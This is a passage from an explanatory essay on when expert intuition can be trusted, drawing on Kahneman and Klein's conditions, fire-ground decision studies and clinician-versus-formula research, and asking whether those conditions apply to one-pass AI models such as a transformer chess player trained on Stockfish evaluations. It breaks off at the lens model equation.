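# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether the same conditions hold for AI judgment

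## What expert intuition and amortized judgment have in common

In an intuitive judgment, an answer comes to mind at once, without the judge knowing which cues produced it. A nurse on a neonatal ward feels that a baby is falling ill before the blood tests come back, or a chess master glances at a board and sees a promising move. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such answers. Researchers in the "heuristics and biases" tradition, who mostly run laboratory experiments, have collected cases where intuition goes wrong, while researchers in "naturalistic decision making", who mostly observe skilled people at work, have collected cases where it succeeds. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work in the first tradition, and Gary Klein, known for his in the second, spent several years working out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that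 intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has learned it through practice with good feedback.

Trained AI models now give answers of a similar kind. A neural network takes in a case and returns an answer after one pass of arithmetic, with no intermediate steps to check. In 2026 the company TypeSafe AI gave the name "System One models" to models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers without generating text. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, describe an open model of this sort, call its ability "machine intuition", and cite Kahneman and Klein on how human experts acquire theirs. The word "intuition" fits AI models only if the two kinds of judgment work alike in the respects that matter for trust.

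### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept the account of intuition given by Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess players. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, the nurse who notices a sick infant is doing the same thing as a small child who recognizes a dog but cannot list the features that make it one.

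The early evidence came from chess, where Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. Simon and William Chase later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. With that many stored patterns, a master can find a good move without calculating every continuation.

The cues are real even when the expert can't name them. When researchers asked neonatal nurses how they spotted infections early, the nurses could not at first explain it. When the interviewers went over particular incidents with them in detail, the nurses described a set of signs, including some that were not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

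Memory produces wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone immediately thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The wrong answer comes as quickly as a right one would, and people have no internal signal that distinguishes skilled intuitions from lucky or mistaken ones. Confidence is therefore weak evidence that an intuition is correct, so Kahneman and Klein judged intuitions by the environment and the expert's training instead.

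### The commander who considers one option

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had commanded. Klein and his colleagues identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. They had expected commanders under time pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, but the commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of the 156, they recognised the situation as a typical case and did what such a case calls for, usually in under a minute. Many officers insisted that they had not been making decisions.

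From these interviews the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model, which runs as follows:

1. The commander matches the scene to a type of situation familiar from earlier fires, using such cues as the colour of the smoke, the heat and the layout of the building.
2. The match brings with it a set of expectations about what will happen next, and a queue of actions with the most typical one at the front.
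3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that first action in this particular place.
4. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it runs into trouble, the commander changes it, and if no change will rescue it, moves on to the next action in the queue.

One officer arrived at a crashed car with an unconscious driver trapped inside and none of the doors working. His crew were shouting for the hydraulic cutting tool, which was the standard procedure. He noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports and thought they could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He pictured the angle of the lift, where a board would support the man's back, and how they would turn him. He ran through it in his mind at least once more, found no problem, and gave the order, and the rescue worked.

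The method finds a workable action quickly, but it can miss a better one. Another commander had to secure a woman who was hanging from the metal supports of a highway sign. In less than a minute he considered and rejected a harness, then a rescue strap, then a new way of using the strap, and settled on a belt that firefighters wear on ladders. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked.

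ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes the imagining in step 3 as a fast simulation of consequences rather than an exhaustive list of pros and cons. Expectations also matter. A lieutenant in the 1988 study led his men into a house and hosed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room was oddly hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a mismatch between the scene and the pattern he knew.

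This evidence has limits. The officers were recalling events, sometimes from years before, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview the same way. They offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than as firm support for their model. They also studied how commanders made decisions, but not how often those decisions were right.

Kahneman and Klein describe the model using two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and almost effortless, and brings the first option to mind. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and imagines how that option would play out. Psychologists dispute whether the mind contains two such systems. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reviews critics who think one system could account for all the evidence, and others who point out that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.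 The argument here relies only on the weaker claim that some answers come straight from recognition and others from working the case through.

### A network that scores a move in one pass

The same contrast is easy to inspect in computer chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses a move by search, which means working out an answer at the time of decision by examining options or reasoning in steps. It follows thousands of possible continuations, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the move that holds up best against the opponent's replies.

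*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess player that chooses moves without considering what the opponent might do next. Its largest network has about 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network receives a short text description of the board and one legal move, and in one pass it returns probabilities for 128 bands of winning chance, from 0% to 100%. The average of that distribution is the move's score. The program repeats this for every legal move, typically about thirty, and plays the one with the highest score.

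Stockfish did all the looking ahead before the network was trained. The researchers took ten million games from a public chess site and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained the network to predict the scores. Its answers are amortized judgments, meaning that a trained model gives them in one pass, using work done in training instead of working out each case afresh. The word comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many uses. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) traces the idea to Gershman and Goodman in 2014, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares it to the chess expert who sees a strong move at a glance. This report uses the term in that broad sense, though in statistics it has a narrower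 one, where a network learns to approximate a probability calculation that would take too much computation to do exactly.

The network could not have memorised its answers, since chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles in the test began from a position in the training data. The network applies what it learned to new positions, and it plays well enough to beat most human opponents.

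Many systems combine quick evaluation with search. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, uses a network's quick scores to guide a search, and Ruoss and colleagues tested it with 400 simulated lines of play per move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) pairs evaluation with System 1 and search with System 2, and adds that search can produce examples that train the evaluator. Language models can also work either way. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) classes a single pass through the network as fast inference and written step-by-step reasoning as slow inference.

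### How close the comparison is

The commander and the network have both learned a mapping from cues to answers, and both use it without inspecting it. Most of the work happened beforehand, over decades of fires for the commander and 24 years' worth of computing for the network. Neither can list the patterns involved, so an observer deciding whether to trust an answer has to ask how the commander or network learned to give it.

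The commander imagines an action before ordering it (step 3 of the model), which the network does not do. As a result, when several moves lead to a certain win, the network gives them nearly the same score and may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by using Stockfish to check such positions. The commander also considers one action at a time, whereas the network scores them all. A second version of the network, trained to output the best move directly, is closer to recognition in Simon's sense.

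People learn from far less data than the chess network, which needed billions of examples. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours of practice, and a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them. The network also had a score for every legal move, including moves no sensible player would make, while a commander mostly finds out what happened after the one action he took. More data could make up for a poorer learner, or it could leave the network dependent on cases that resemble its data.

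A model usually stops learning when its training ends, whereas the commander who lost hold of the woman on the sign would remember the rope next time. A network with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same position every time, and Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that an opponent who played their network repeatedly would find its weak spots. Letting a model gain experience while in use does not reliably help. In *Counting on Thinking*, language models' direct answers became more confident but worse over repeated games, and the models still gave too much weight to the latest letters in a sequence.

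Finally, a model has nothing at stake when it errs. Kahneman and Klein suggest that the experts Klein studied were less prone to overconfidence "perhaps in part because of the direct personal risks it poses". They also note that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their field. But these professionals also use standard methods and get clear feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution comes from personal risk. If most of it comes from feedback, a model trained with the right penalties for error might learn the same caution anyway.

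### Distribution shift and calibration

Two more terms help describe when a fast judgment fails. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, an imaginary spam filter might be trained on mail that is 90% English and 10% French, and sort 95% of English messages correctly but only 60% of French ones. It would be right 91.5% of the time on mail with that mix. In an office where half the mail is French, the same filter would be right 77.5% of the time. Cases unfamiliar to a model, such as messages in a language missing from its training, are "out of distribution".

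People have the same problem with unfamiliar cases. One incident in the firefighter study was a fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain, and the local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They relied on recognition at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They argued, spent a day away from the fire to plan, and called in consultants who had seen fires of that size and knew what to do. The officers could at least tell that the fire was beyond their expertise, and they slowed down. A network that answers in one pass takes as long on an unfamiliar case as on a familiar one, so any warning has to come from the confidence attached to its answer.

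A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that gives answers with 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident. Roitman gives the example of a spam filter that marks 500 emails as 95% likely to be spam and another 500 as 5% likely. If 400 of the first batch and 200 of the second turn out to be spam, the true rates are 80% and 40%. The first batch does contain more spam, but the filter's percentages are not accurate. Expected calibration error, a common measure, averages the gaps between predicted and true rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here the gaps are 15 and 35 points, so the error is 25 points.

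Calibration alone doesn't make a judgment useful. If 60% of all mail is spam, a filter that gives every message a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. Some scoring methods reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one who reports either 90% or 50% scores 0.25, so reporting the true chance gives the best average score.

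A shift in the inputs can ruin a model's calibration without any visible sign. Suppose the bilingual filter attaches 90% confidence to every answer. That is about right on its training mix, where 91.5% of its answers are correct. On French mail alone it still attaches 90%, but only 60% of its answers are correct, much like the person who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents. Kahneman and Klein advised people to set the feeling of confidence aside and examine the regularity of the environment and the quality of the learning. Do the same conditions also separate the model's good judgments from its bad ones?

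## What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman and Klein came to their joint advice from opposite experiences. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the "illusion of validity". Around the same time he read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had gathered about 20 comparisons in which simple formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians. Klein's formative experience was with the fire commanders, who quickly came up with workable plans.

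### How two opposed schools wrote one article

The two schools judged experts by different standards. In naturalistic decision making, a fire captain usually counts as an expert if colleagues agree that a fire would have spread less under that captain than under another. Researchers who study heuristics and biases compare professionals with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can do better than any trainee and still do worse than the formula, so the two schools could study the same person and one could report skill while the other reported failure.

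In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman complains of "angry science", in which each side attacks the weakest part of the other's case. He preferred that opponents commit to a joint paper or experiment, and he invited Klein to try this on the question of where intuition succeeds and where it fails. According to Klein's *Conversations With Kahneman*, they began in 2004 and soon stopped trying to persuade each other. They continued for about six years, although colleagues on both sides objected.

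Kahneman and Klein concluded that their schools had been studying different kinds of intuition. Klein's experts recognised patterns they had learned, while Kahneman's subjects often had no relevant skill but thought of an answer anyway. For example, people are told that Julie, a student about to graduate, could read fluently at age four, and are asked to guess her average grade. Most think at once of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, though early reading predicts grades only weakly. They have answered the easier question of how precocious she was, and the grade comes to mind as easily as a move does to a chess master.

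### An environment with valid cues

Their first condition is that the environment must offer valid cues. Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if it has stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. The expert does not need to know what the cues are, but it must be possible in principle to specify them. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a baby gives some sign before an infection becomes obvious. A trader has more difficulty predicting a share price from public information, because if that information showed that the price was going to rise, buyers would already have bid it up.

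In a zero-validity environment, outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein include in this class the future prices of individual shares and long-term political forecasts, partly because the political scientist Philip Tetlock had found that experts forecast no better than newspaper readers. They add that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had happened to be female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could have worked out how.

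Poker is uncertain too, but Kahneman and Klein count it as a highly valid environment. Suppose a player can recognise hands that win 60% of the time. She will lose about four in ten of those bets, but over 100 bets at even money she can expect to finish 20 bets ahead. The cards she sees have a stable relationship to the outcome, even though no single hand is certain. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class, but this is harder to check because a general can't fight the same battle many times.

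### Practice and feedback

The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman later counted three conditions, presumably because he listed practice and feedback separately. Kahneman and Klein expect sufficiently talented people to develop skill eventually if both conditions hold. Without them, they attribute correct intuitions to luck.

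Professionals can get good feedback on one part of their job and poor feedback on another. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts soon find out whether many of their short-term judgments were right, but feedback on their long-term judgments comes late, if at all, and is open to interpretation. Their short-term successes make them confident, and they carry that confidence over to questions on which they have learned little.

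Poker also shows that feedback can't be "unequivocal" on every judgment, because a good bet can lose. A player with no skill will win six or more out of ten even bets about 38% of the time, so ten bets are weak evidence of skill. She will win 60 or more out of 100 only about 3% of the time. In an uncertain environment, practice has to be long enough for luck to average out, and the less a cue improves the odds, the longer that takes.

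### The doctor who was always right

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, calls a learning environment kind if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in wrong answers.

His most striking example comes from *The Right Track* (1980), in which the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas describes the chief of the medical ward at Roosevelt Hospital in New York. Thomas's father was an intern there in 1905, and the chief was known for spotting typhoid fever early. He went from bed to bed feeling each patient's tongue, repeatedly diagnosed typhoid, and a week or so later turned out to be right. He was spreading the disease with his hands. In Kahneman and Klein's slightly different version, he first had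 an intuition and then felt the tongue to confirm it, but either way he made his own predictions come true.

The doctor comes close to meeting both conditions as they stand. He had plenty of practice, typhoid regularly followed his diagnosis, and the feedback was fairly quick and unambiguous. But he never left a patient untouched for comparison, so he couldn't discover that he was causing the disease. Kahneman and Klein say that validity describes the "causal and statistical structure" of an environment, and he got the causal part wrong. Their requirement that feedback be "rapid and unequivocal" does not cover this problem, because feedback also has to show what would have happened if the judge had acted differently.

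The same problem arises in less dramatic settings. Hogarth points out that taking one action can prevent people from learning what would have happened if they had taken another. A bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. If its loan officers are wrong about a whole class of applicants and reject them all, its records won't show the mistake.

### Fractionated expertise and misplaced confidence

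A professional may have real skill at some tasks and none at others that look similar. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in the professions. Auditors who are good with "hard" data such as unpaid customer accounts may be much worse at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Both the professionals and the people who rely on them have trouble seeing where the skill stops.

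Klein was thinking of people who do the same job every day and occasionally meet an unfamiliar situation, such as a doctor whose patient's symptoms fit no known pattern. Kahneman was thinking of people who take knowledge that serves them well for one purpose and use it for another. The danger is greater in Kahneman's cases, because everything looks familiar. A stock analyst, for example, knows a company's products, managers and accounts, and nothing in them shows that the question has changed from whether the company is good to whether its stock is worth the price.

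Confidence is a poor guide here because it depends largely on how consistent the evidence is. If three colleagues tell an analyst the same rumour, and all three heard it from one person, the consistent story makes the analyst feel sure, though it has only one weak source. Kahneman and Klein say that redundant, flimsy evidence like this tends to make people too confident.

Kahneman and Klein accept that good experts notice when a situation is abnormal, as the lieutenant did in the house with the basement fire. They still distrust confidence because people, including experts, are poor at telling where their own answers come from. They treat this as a separate ability from detecting a break in a familiar pattern, which experts can be good at. An expert's remark that "something is odd here" therefore deserves more attention than "I'm sure". The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence, since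 unskilled people also fail to notice what they are missing.

### When a formula does better

In the article, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns measurements into a judgment, a definition that also fits a trained network. Kahneman's colleagues were proud of formulas that beat human judges, while Klein's usually distrusted algorithms. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless agreed that algorithms significantly outperform people in two quite different situations.

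Formulas can outperform people in environments of very low validity, where cues are weak and people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. Suppose a cue points to the right answer 55% of the time. A formula that always follows the cue is right 55% of the time. A person who follows it in 60% of cases and overrules it in the other 40% is right only 51% of the time (0.6 × 55% plus 0.4 × 45%). The formula is still wrong nearly half the time, but the person loses most of the cue's small advantage.

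The other situation is an environment of very high validity, where people already get almost everything right and their remaining errors come from lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein's example is automatic transport systems in airports. Between these extremes, people who have enough experience and quick feedback will usually find simple, valid cues for themselves. As far as Kahneman and Klein knew, no study had found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula detected and used.

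Kahneman and Klein give lending as their example of a job that algorithms should take over. Banks that replaced loan officers with formulas made decisions faster, at lower cost, and with less improper influence from race and sex. They class lending as a low-validity task because few borrowers default. That is an odd reason by their own definition, since a rare event can still have reliable warning signs.

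They agreed with Klein's school that building an algorithm takes favourable conditions, and they list five:

1. The builders are confident that they have an adequate list of variables.
2. There is a reliable and measurable criterion, meaning an outcome to check the formula against.
3. There is a body of similar cases.
4. The benefits justify the cost.
5. Conditions are unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete.

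Consumer lending meets most of these conditions easily. A bank has records of many similar loans, and each borrower either repaid or didn't. Nobody has comparable records of house fires, with the smoke, heat and building layout measured and the results of different commands recorded. These conditions partly explain why Klein found so much expertise in fields that had no competing formula.

The fifth requirement concerns the future, so builders can never fully check it in advance. A formula fitted during a housing boom keeps applying the same weights after prices fall. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to supervise algorithms and watch for relevant changes in the environment. But they cite evidence of "automation bias", the tendency of operators to become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. They say adequate supervision is difficult but do not explain how to achieve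 it. Supervisors may well miss a relevant change if they are least alert when the algorithm has been working well for years.

### Can anyone know the validity in advance?

This advice depends on knowing which environments are valid, and Kahneman and Klein admit that finding out "is not always easy". They say Tetlock could not have known how his study of forecasters would come out. After the forecasters failed so consistently, Kahneman and Klein concluded that the environment was to blame and the task was impossible. If that were the only way to measure validity, the advice would be nearly circular, because people would learn to distrust experts in a field only after watching them fail, and would have no guidance about a new field.

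Experts' failures also don't always show which condition, if any, was missing. Someone who forecasts events ten years ahead gets very little feedback, so the forecasters may have failed the second condition as well as the first. Baseball scouts, another example in the article, had useful cues and ample opportunity to learn, yet they gave too much weight to a player's looks and neglected variables that mattered.

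Success is not a safe guide to expertise either, because some people succeed by luck. If 1,000 fund managers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row, and probably one will do so ten years in a row. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set a stricter standard by requiring an expert's superior performance to be reproducible. They add that coherent reasoning is not enough, since an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars without predicting anything. But people still have to wait for a track record before they can apply this standard.

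There are two ways to assess validity without relying on experts. One is to reason about how the environment works, as in the argument about share prices or the observation that chess has fixed rules and players can see the whole position. The other is to fit a formula to past cases and test it on new ones. If the formula does better than chance, valid cues exist, whether or not experts use them.

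A formula's failure to predict outcomes does not prove that an environment lacks validity, because its builders may have left out the right variables. A formula built from the textbooks would have missed some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used. It is therefore easier to show in advance that an environment is valid than that it isn't. Calling an environment "zero-validity" because everyone has failed to predict it so far is a reasonable bet, but a better method could prove it wrong.

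### Learning a skill and trusting an answer

The article asks when people should trust a professional's intuition, but its two conditions describe how skill develops. A professional can be skilled and still have untrustworthy intuitions about a particular case. For example, a firefighter who knows ordinary house fires thoroughly may face a burning skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding. Kahneman and Klein mention this case and say that the firefighter has had no opportunity to learn the rules of such a fire. A judge who meets the conditions in general may therefore fail them for the case at hand.

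Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the distinction explicit. They separate the setting where a person learns from the "target" setting where the person applies what they have learned, and ask how well the two match. Their running example is a personnel manager who selects applicants with a test and watches how the people hired turn out. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, or differ only by chance, the environment is kind. It becomes wicked when the settings differ systematically:

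- The manager hires only people with high scores, and so never sees how low scorers would have done.
- The local university lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying, but the manager doesn't realise it.
- The people hired get excellent mentors and do well because of them, and the manager gives the test the credit.
- The manager judges by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with how well people do the job.

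More experience helps with chance differences between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned, but it may not help with systematic ones. A manager who hires a thousand high scorers still knows nothing about low scorers. Hogarth and colleagues say that people usually assume the two settings match. Even people who know that some cases are missing often have no clear way to correct for them.

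Their framework adds an explicit check, which the 2009 conditions only imply, that the case resembles those the judge learned from. Even when it does, the conditions support trusting the judge's answers overall, not every individual answer. A skilled poker player is right to make a bet that wins 60% of the time, even though she loses it the other 40%.

Kahneman and Klein cite chess as one of the few activities in which a master "will not encounter challenges that are genuinely new". Taken literally, this is wrong, because most games soon reach a position nobody has played before. They themselves attribute the uncertainty in chess to the enormous number of possible developments. They also write that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, so even grandmasters met positions their training had not fully prepared them for.

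A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The rules of chess never change, and most new positions contain arrangements of pieces that a master has seen many times. What the master learned about those arrangements stays true, whereas a change in the economy might make a banker's experience outdated. But stable rules don't guarantee that every position will look familiar. A master's quick judgment should be more reliable in positions made of common patterns than in strange ones, and players or researchers can test this by comparing results in the two.

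### What they still disputed

Kahneman pushed for the article's subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree", which Klein considers somewhat misleading "because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman has said they agreed on most things, though he described the article as "a bit in two voices". In his later lecture he said they "did not really agree". Part of the difference was taste, as Klein enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules that lead to stupid mistakes, while Kahneman enjoyed seeing smug experts fail. Klein also still disliked the word "bias". He thinks the rules of thumb behind many errors are generally valuable, and that Kahneman's school neglected their benefits.

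Kahneman and Klein disagreed on more practical points in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly after the article appeared. Klein said executives can "never" trust their guts, if trusting means acting without worrying. He wanted people to treat a gut feeling as important data and then deliberately evaluate it, much as the fire commanders he studied imagined a plan before ordering it. Kahneman replied that people have to follow their intuition under time pressure but otherwise should not take it at face value.

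They differed more sharply about unusual problems. Kahneman trusted experts on things they had dealt with many times, such as a surgeon's routine operations, but was wary of their intuitions about anything close to unique. Klein granted that mergers and other big corporate decisions do not take place in high-validity environments, but thought they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. The 2009 article could not settle this, because it requires an environment of "sufficient regularity" without defining how much is sufficient.

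Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about checklists. Klein approved of them for pilots before takeoff, but thought them less useful in complex and ambiguous situations, where a person needs expertise to tell whether a step applies. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in low-validity situations, because a checklist may restrain overconfidence. They may have had different kinds of checklist in mind. Klein described rules of the form "if this, then do that", while Kahneman wanted questions about process, such as where each number came from and whether the sources were independent.

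Kahneman and Klein both liked Klein's "premortem". Before a project starts, the team imagines that the project has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down reasons why. Kahneman guessed that the exercise would rarely stop a plan but would often improve it.

Kahneman and Klein never agreed about when to consult intuition. Klein argued that techniques for reducing errors can hinder insights, and he thought quick first judgments help people decide which information is relevant. Kahneman advised people to postpone intuition as long as possible, because a buyer who settles early on a price for a company, for instance, will give that number too much weight later. Neither offered evidence in the interview on how many errors or insights a delay prevents.

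## Studies of human experts that test the conditions

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to twenty years of firefighting or psychotherapy and then compare their intuitions, so they have tested the two conditions, valid cues and practice with good feedback, less directly. They have compared professions, interviewed experts, measured professionals' accuracy against that of formulas, scored forecasts and run short learning experiments.

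### Comparing professions

By the early 1990s, psychologists who studied decisions had mostly found that experts judged poorly, while those who studied thinking and memory had mostly found impressive skill. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had concentrated on experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive researchers had concentrated on fields like physics, where the problem stays the same while the expert thinks about it.

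Kahneman and Klein summarise his review, which sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed:

- **Good performance:** livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- **Poor performance:** stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
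- **Good at some tasks and poor at others:** nurses, physicians and auditors.

Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. The main ones are these:

| Where experts do well | Where experts do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | The thing they judge keeps changing |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
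| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Predictability, repetition and feedback are close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But these features tend to occur together, so the lists can't show which of them matter. A grain inspector examines a sample that doesn't change, and does so many times a day. A court judge who predicts whether a defendant will reoffend is judging the behaviour of a person whose circumstances will change, and may never learn what happened.

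Some experts perform well even when the problem keeps changing. Weather changes constantly, yet Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Test pilots also deal with changing situations, and Shanteau's review put them among the good performers. Larrick and Feiler attribute the forecasters' success to reliable cues and daily practice, with a clear result within 24 hours. A clinical psychologist, by contrast, may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. This comparison fits both conditions, reliable cues and good feedback, but it can't separate their effects, because the forecasters have better cues as well as better feedback. They also use statistical models, so their accuracy doesn't come from intuition alone.

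The results of comparisons like these also depend on what the experts are compared with. Larrick and Feiler give the example of National Football League teams, which take turns choosing college players. Players chosen earlier tend to have better careers, so the scouts have some skill. But no team reliably chooses better than the others, because all of them spend heavily on scouting. A researcher who compared the teams only with one another would see what looks like luck and might conclude that scouts have no skill.

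### Nurses who noticed infections early

Unlike a ranking of professions, interviews can show what cues experts use. In their study of neonatal nurses, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used a method called cognitive task analysis. Interviewers ask experts about particular incidents rather than for a general theory of their own skill, which experts are often bad at giving.

The study is good evidence for the first condition. Some of the signs the nurses used were the opposite of those in adults, so the nurses could hardly have been repeating what they had learned about adults. According to Kahneman and Klein, Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital. They used the signs to build a training programme for new nurses that spread widely.

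Interviews about past incidents are limited evidence that any particular hunch deserves trust, because they don't count false alarms. Suppose a nurse has a bad feeling about 30 babies in a year and 3 of them turn out to have infections. She will remember those 3 and may well forget the other 27. To find out how reliable nurses' hunches are, researchers would need to record each hunch before the test results arrive, and also count the infections that nobody suspected.

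A training programme also relies on a list of cues to replace the experience that produced it. An experiment on skin disease described by Larrick and Feiler suggests that this works for beginners. Doctors diagnosed conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Every item on the list was accurate, but only some were relevant. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not they saw the photograph afterwards. The list seems to have interfered with the experienced doctors' own way of picking out the relevant features.

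### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl's 1954 review compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas that did better used only part of the information the clinicians had. The comparison shows how well an expert could have done with the same information, which interviews and rankings do not.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the accuracy of clinicians and formulas in 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinician was better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and much more accurate on some very different tasks, including predicting college grades, length of psychiatric hospitalization, job turnover and suicide attempts.

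The evidence shows that a clinician's judgment rarely adds accuracy when a formula is available, and a formula is usually cheaper. It doesn't show that clinical judgment is worthless, because clinicians did about as well as the formula in 65 of the studies, nearly half. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage in these studies to low validity.

That explanation fits suicide attempts better than it fits throat infections, where the formulas were also far ahead. A laboratory can determine within days whether a throat infection is bacterial, so doctors could in principle learn from quick, clear feedback. They may not have received it if they rarely ordered the test or treated patients without waiting for the result. The 136 studies can't resolve this because they measured the accuracy of the clinicians' final judgments, not what the clinicians had been able to learn.

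The contests also leave out firefighting and most of the other work that Klein studied, for lack of records to build a formula from.

### A formula that copies the clinician

People could predict less accurately than formulas because they use the wrong cues or because they use the right cues inconsistently. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found a way to study inconsistency separately. He had in mind someone like a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who judges from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist has learned from experience, but he also gets bored, tired and distracted, and may judge the same case differently on different days. Goldberg wanted to keep what the psychologist had learned and remove the variation.

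His data came from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient they saw only a set of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. They rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, and Goldberg could check the ratings against hospital diagnoses. He proceeded as follows:

1. He took one clinician's ratings and found the 11 weights that best reproduced them. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gave a number close to the clinician's own rating.
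2. He used these weights to rate the patients again. This "model of the judge" had never seen a diagnosis, only the clinician's ratings.
3. He compared the clinician and the model with the true diagnoses.

The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied, even when Goldberg built a model from a small set of cases and tested it on new ones. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

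That is a small gain, and the typical model beat the typical clinician in only five of the seven groups of patients. But the models used no new information about the patients.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from the "lens model", a way of analysing judgment that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the outcome. The equation divides a judge's accuracy into parts:

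rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

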